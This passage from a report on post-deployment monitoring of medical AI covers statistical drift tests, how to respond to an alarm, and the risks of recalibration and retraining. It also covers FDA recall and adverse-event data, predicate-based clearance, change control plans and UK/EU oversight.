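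The low starting point of 45.2% is harder to explain. In two of the scans, the software found none of the 12 nodules even before any degradation. Soliman treats the figure as typical of a model on unfamiliar data, but the model's training set, LUNA16, comes from the same public collection as the test scans. A fault in how the scans were prepared could therefore explain it. The pilot also didn't report how many false alarms the software raised, and no community hospital has tried the method yet.

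A hospital can still use the idea to choose which input to monitor. Every CT scan records its slice thickness, so software can count thick-slice scans without any diagnosis. If the 19-point drop held for a hospital's own product, a rise in the share of 5 mm scans from zero to 30% would lower overall sensitivity by about six points. The hospital could detect that rise and change its scanning protocol before it had confirmed any misses.

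### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that current monitoring is too informal. Clinicians occasionally check average scores by hand, and patients may be harmed before the clinicians notice a decline. The paper recommends that hospitals use statistical tests with stated error rates, so that someone else could repeat the check and reach the same conclusion. It proposes separate tests for two questions.

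To find out whether the data have changed, the hospital tests:

H₀: P₀ = P₁ against H₁: P₀ ≠ P₁

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the data before and after release. To find out whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount, it tests:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after release, and τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. In this scheme, when the hospital detects a shift in the data, it tests the model's performance. If performance has fallen, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model.

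Separating the questions stops a hospital from retraining a model because of a harmless shift. Setting τ in advance also makes clinicians decide how large a fall would matter before they see a result they might want to explain away.

This tolerance, however, greatly increases the number of cases needed. In the earlier example, 69 cases were enough to tell 80% sensitivity from 90%. If the hospital tolerates a fall of five points, it has to show that sensitivity is below 85%, which takes about 342 cases if the true sensitivity is 80%. At ten cases a month, collecting them would take almost three years.

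A formal test can also give false reassurance when it finds nothing. With 20 confirmed cases, a hospital could keep the false-alarm rate below 5% by raising an alarm only at five or more misses. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, this test would fail to detect the fall 63% of the time. A hospital using the test assumes that the model still works until the data show otherwise, although before release the developer had to prove that it worked. For a dangerous condition, the hospital could reverse the burden of proof and require regular evidence that sensitivity remains above a minimum. It should at least report the confidence interval with the result, so that "no significant fall" after 20 cases doesn't look as reassuring as it would after 500.

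The order of the tests creates another gap, because a hospital that tests performance only after it detects a shift in the inputs will miss changes that don't affect the inputs. Dolin and colleagues include a test for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but it needs confirmed outcomes, which the hospital usually lacks. They acknowledge this shortage as an open problem, along with the low power of tests on data with many variables. They make a good case for stating error rates and tolerances in advance, but a hospital also needs regular audits that don't depend on a drift alarm.

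### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that a result is unusual but does not identify the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) advises laboratories to decide in advance which results require action and when the software should give no answer. Without these rules, staff may keep using a failing model while they discuss what to do.

The investigation should start with the data feed, because faults there are common and often easy to fix. Staff can then compare results by scanner, ward and patient group, and look for recent changes in treatment or record-keeping. Feng and colleagues suggest that the team responsible for AI should join the hospital's mailing lists, so that it learns about new guidelines or machines before they affect the model.

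| Cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Missing, late or wrongly formatted inputs | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
| A different outcome rate, with ranking intact | Recalibrate the predicted risks |
| A new relation between inputs and outcomes | Retrain the model and test it again |
| Failure on one scanner or group of patients | Restrict the model to the others |
| A dangerous failure, or one nobody can explain | Suspend or withdraw the model |

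Recalibration converts the old predicted risks into new ones, usually by estimating the intercept and slope in the calibration equation from recent outcomes. Because it estimates only two numbers, it needs far less data than retraining. It normally leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't reverse a fall in AUROC. Retraining can reverse one, but a model retrained on a small recent sample may overfit. Feng and colleagues note that medical data usually accumulate slowly, and that simple updates can often be highly effective.

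They expect hospitals and suppliers to share the work. A supplier can learn from many hospitals at once, so it is better placed to make large updates, while each hospital makes local adjustments. They also want an independent body to do the monitoring, because a supplier that monitors its own product has an interest in good results. Some large hospitals already do a good deal of monitoring themselves. Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*. Luis and colleagues report that it monitors usage, failures, data drift and user feedback on daily, weekly and yearly schedules.

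When a faulty data feed causes a model's errors, recalibration can hide the problem and make accurate predictions wrong. Suppose every patient has a 20% risk, but half have late blood results. The model gives those patients 10% and correctly gives the rest 20%. The average prediction is 15%, so the hospital raises everyone's predicted odds by the same factor until the average is 20%. The average is now correct, but patients with late results get about 14%, which is still too low, and the others get about 26%, which is too high.

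Automatic corrections carry a similar risk. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that an alarm threshold assumes new images resemble those used to set it. After a change of scanner, software could adjust the scores so that the model flags the same share of patients as before. That would be sensible if only the scanner had changed, but if the disease had also become twice as common, the adjustment would cancel about half of the alarms, many of them correct.

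The Toronto study showed that retraining can make a model worse. Training for longer at each update made the model forget what it had learned earlier and overfit to recent patients. Guan and colleagues warn that such forgetting can affect future patients with rare conditions, because the latest data may contain few examples of those conditions. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing older cases into the new training data or by keeping part of the network fixed.

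More data did not always help either. When Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at academic hospitals. The model that performed best at one academic hospital was trained without data from another academic hospital. A supplier that updates one model for all its customers could therefore improve the model's average performance while making it worse for some of them.

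For these reasons, a hospital should treat an updated model as a new one. It can run the old and new versions silently on the same patients, compare them within the groups most likely to be harmed by the update, and keep the old version available in case the update fails. If neither version is good enough, the hospital can withdraw the model, but patients then lose whatever benefit it still provided. A screening clinic with no specialist might do better to keep using a model whose performance has dropped for a few weeks, with extra human checks, than to stop screening.

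## What regulators' records show and what the rules require

A hospital that finds a fault in a model can stop using it, but other hospitals may not hear about the fault. Regulators keep national records, including which devices they have authorised, which makers have recalled and which have drawn complaints. These records cover far more devices than any study of a single model, but they contain little about how accurate each device is in use.

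### Recalls of AI devices

In the United States, a recall is any correction or removal of a medical device that violates a law the FDA enforces. It may be a software update or a complete withdrawal from the market. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by risk, from Class I (a reasonable chance of serious harm or death) to Class III (little chance of any harm).

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database, which found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised AI devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single fault in software shared by five products could count five times. Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to lost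 or delayed function. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which were probably unrelated to a model's accuracy.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate reported for all devices that used the same route to market. The comparison is somewhat biased against AI devices because many are only a few years old and have not had time for late recalls, which raises the share of early ones.

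Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices with no recall after one, three and five years, using a method that accounts for devices followed for only a short time. About 3.4% of devices were recalled in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. So the yearly rate roughly halved after the first year and again after the third. One would expect this pattern if some devices reached the market with faults that a better test could have found.

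However, AI devices do not seem to be recalled unusually often. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a recall rate of 5.8% up to July 2023, lower than the rate for other devices cleared through the same route.

### Do devices without clinical evidence have more recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the year, the medical specialty and whether the maker was publicly traded. Being made by a publicly traded company was even more strongly linked to recalls (odds ratio 5.9). They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, so more people could notice a fault.

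*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The study found more recalls among devices without a clinical study, but the difference shrank after adjustment.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk, adjusted (95% credible interval) |
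|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The last column is for one typical kind of device, a radiology machine with built-in AI software, so the risks are not simply the middle column adjusted up or down. The three intervals overlap almost completely.

The difference is likely smaller partly because Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware, while Lee and colleagues did not. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Ren's team also used a statistical method that pulls weak links towards zero, so it may understate a real link.

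Whether a device has a reported clinical study is also a crude measure of the evidence behind it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which analysed the same 43 recalls, found reported clinical studies for 13 of the recalled devices but design details for only four. The records are consistent with better testing preventing recalls, but they don't establish that it does.

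### Why recalls are a poor count of failures

Someone has to notice a fault before a maker can recall a device. Suppose a cancer detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses ten cancers in every 100 even when it works as authorised. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it will miss 20. The ten extra misses look no different from the expected ten, so a doctor who sees one has no reason to suspect a fault. Detecting the change requires counting both the misses and the cancers, and regulators' databases contain neither number.

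In the US, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 of these reports from 2010 to 2023 for the 823 AI devices they examined. They argue that the category of "malfunction" doesn't suit a model that performs poorly because its patients differ from those in its training data.

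Two product categories, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. The four largest categories account for only 82% in the paper's own table, so the claim in its text that fewer than five devices account for over 98% can't be right. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and in both the family said the device was not involved.

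The number of reports about a product is a poor guide to its safety. A large number may only mean that the maker is diligent, and nobody knows how often people use each device. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an article by a regulatory consultancy, lists 244 stand-alone AI devices in ten categories with no adverse event reports or recalls, including software that detects cancers and fractures. The figure of zero is doubtful, since Babic and colleagues list two reports in one of those categories, but even a handful would be implausibly few for software that must sometimes miss a cancer. Hardian's explanation, that neither users nor makers bother to report errors, seems more likely than that hospitals don't use the products or that the products never fail.

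Recalls often come without any public warning. In the data from Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no entry in either the US reporting database or the European safety notices that the team searched. The makers may have found these faults themselves.

### Surveillance plans and hospital checks

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The review covered 692 devices and counted those whose approval documents included a prospective study after release, which is narrower than a surveillance plan. A company may also monitor its product without mentioning it in a public summary, so the 9% is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how many monitor their products.

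Hospitals report much more checking. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals said they used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. The table covers that 71%.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
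| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did no checks. Most of those that didn't report checking said they didn't know whether they did, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. In one year, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

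The survey probably gives a favourable picture. Only 51% of hospitals responded, though the researchers weighted the answers to allow for this, and nobody verified the answers. A single check soon after launch counts the same as monthly monitoring. The percentages also depend on how researchers count the answers. For 2023, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals checked accuracy, while the 61% mentioned earlier comes from another analysis of the same survey, reported by MedTech Dive.

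The 9% and the 79% also describe different products. Many hospital models come from the record system's supplier or the hospital's own staff, and may not be on the FDA's list of devices. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both leaving these models unregulated and treating them as commercial devices.

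### Clearance by similarity to an existing device

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) puts the share at 96.4%. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device already legally on the market. This means that the two have the same intended use and that any difference in technology doesn't make the new device less safe or effective. A maker with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later devices can use that product as their predicate.

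A performance gate applies when the maker has to support its claim with data. The maker may score the software on labelled cases and compare the result with that of the predicate device, or with a goal fixed in advance, such as the 85% sensitivity that IDx discussed with the FDA. Clearance doesn't require a prospective study in patients. In the count described earlier, only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices had a registered prospective trial.

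Comparing a new device with its predicate has two weaknesses. If the makers tested the two devices on different cases, the scores aren't directly comparable. A new device with 90% sensitivity on obvious tumours may be worse than a predicate with 88% on faint ones. Small losses can also add up. Suppose reviewers accept a new device if its sensitivity is no more than three points below its predicate's. If the first device has a sensitivity of 90% and each later device uses the previous one as its predicate, the fifth successor could have a sensitivity of only 75%, even though every device passed.

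That is a worst case, because makers usually want to beat their competitors and reviewers can ask for more data. But chains of predicates do exist, and Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, since many predicates never had rigorous clinical validation. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that most predicates for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 were recent, and that a growing number used AI themselves. Fewer than a fifth of the 168 had complete public figures for sensitivity and specificity, so hospitals often can't find out what score a device passed with.

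### Updating a model within approved limits

A maker normally needs a new FDA review for a major change to a device. A predetermined change control plan removes this requirement for changes the maker can describe beforehand. The maker submits the plan with its original application, stating which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it. In 2024, 16.7% of newly authorised AI devices, or about 28, were reported to have such a plan.

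Each plan therefore sets its own performance standard that updates must meet. The table gives an invented example of a plan and two updates for software that detects pneumothorax. The maker tests each update on 300 new X-rays that show the condition and a larger number that don't.

| Acceptance criterion | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 85% | 86% | 88% |
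| Specificity is at least 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Sensitivity is at least 85% on every brand of X-ray machine | Lowest is 87% | Lowest is 79% |
| Intended patients stay the same | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Maker may release it | Maker may not release it under the plan |

Update B is better on average, but it fails because it misses too many cases on one brand of machine. It would have passed under a plan with only the first two criteria. The number of test cases also matters. Update A finds 90% of the 300 test cases, so its confidence interval starts at about 86%. If it had found 90% of only 100 cases, the interval would have started at about 83% and the update would have failed.

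The criteria in this example are fixed numbers. If the plan allowed each version to be slightly worse than the last, losses in performance could build up as they do in a chain of predicates. A plan also covers only changes to the model, so it doesn't help when the model stays the same and a hospital's patients or machines change, unless the maker monitors for this and has a suitable update ready.

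### The FDA's position at the end of 2026

The FDA has asked for public input on how organisations evaluate AI devices after deployment, but it has not yet set a standard method for measuring how they perform in use. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop one. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build a framework for tracking devices over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals. ECRI has also expanded its existing network for reporting device problems to cover problems with AI, and has begun to receive reports.

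For generative AI, which includes language models, the FDA is at an earlier stage. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess risk, test devices before release and monitor them afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the discussion paper, including some on agents and on the general-purpose models that many devices share. The discussion paper changes no rules. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that it is not draft guidance and that it leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

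AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a proposed two-step competency assessment before release, with benchmarking outside the clinic followed by clinical confirmation. The first step resembles the medical exams that language models already pass and has the same weaknesses, so the assessment's value depends largely on how demanding the second step is. If the second step uses real patients and the staff who will work with the device, it could reveal problems like those in the Oxford chatbot study, where people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone.

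Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

### Duties after release in the UK and the EU

Besides reporting individual accidents, makers in the EU must already submit periodic safety reports, which Hardian would like the FDA to require too. They must also issue a field safety notice when they correct a fault, and national regulators publish these notices. Mirugwe considers the EU's AI Act the most demanding regime before release, but notes that it doesn't yet include rules on when a maker must run a trial that measures patients' outcomes.

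Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight from the approval process into everyday use. For makers, this means conditional authorisation and duties to monitor their products. The UK and the US have not yet settled the details for generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from the two countries' regulators discussed their unfinished plans at a conference in October.

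European records are harder to search than American ones. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues) reviewed 20 regulators' databases as of May 2025. Most didn't mark which devices used AI, and the UK's public register didn't give device names at all. The EU's shared database, EUDAMED, still lacked its planned sections on safety incidents and surveillance, so each country kept its own records. Ren and colleagues had to use software to collect notices from the websites of 18 national regulators. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether makers are doing all that European law requires.

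### Evidence before release or monitoring after it

Mirugwe wants regulators to authorise a diagnostic tool only after its maker has tested it prospectively on varied groups of patients outside the development sites and reported the results for each group. Mirugwe cites TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, as a sign that such tools can succeed. A study at several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer deaths. Mirugwe accepts that much medical data is private and hard to share, and would phase in the requirements.

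The case for earlier release is that hospitals will need to monitor a model however well it did on its first test, because performance varies between sites and over time. If the model works, waiting also delays its benefits, which is a particular problem for generative AI because makers replace models so quickly.

Which side is right about a given device depends largely on how quickly someone would notice a failure. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of preventing ten deaths a month across a country and a 20% chance of causing ten, and a one-year trial would reveal which. Releasing the model immediately would save an expected 96 lives during that year (0.8 × 120), before subtracting the deaths it might cause. The expected harm is two deaths for each month that a bad model stays in use (0.2 × 10). Early release is therefore better if monitoring would catch a bad model within four years. If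 the odds are even, the limit falls to one year.

National monitoring could detect a fall in sensitivity much faster than a single hospital can. The hospital in the earlier example, with ten confirmed cases a month, needed about seven months to detect a ten-point fall. Fifty such hospitals pooling their results would have enough cases in about four days, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses. This speed is a good argument for a shared framework like the one ECRI is to develop. However, pooling works only for a fault that affects all the hospitals, and a fault at just one would still take months to find.

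Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clearance expires unless the maker supplies confirming data. Patients would get the device early, the regulator wouldn't have to prove harm to remove it, and the maker would have a reason to pay for the study. Enforcement is the weak point because by the expiry date hospitals may depend on the device and press the regulator to extend the deadline.

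Harvey, who also works with Hardian, thinks the new monitoring duties will help patients only if regulators enforce them and someone funds the work. The US reporting database is nearly empty even though the law already requires serious events to be reported, which supports this concern. Harvey and Hardian have a commercial interest in regulatory work, but the counts come from public records.

Schabacker asked buyers to settle, before they introduce a tool, "who has the authority" to act when someone in the hospital notices a problem. One person may be able to override a single result, but a hospital also has to decide who can suspend the device across a department and who can approve its return. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Several groups can share that work, but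 if none of them can switch the model off, staff may go on using it while the groups confer.
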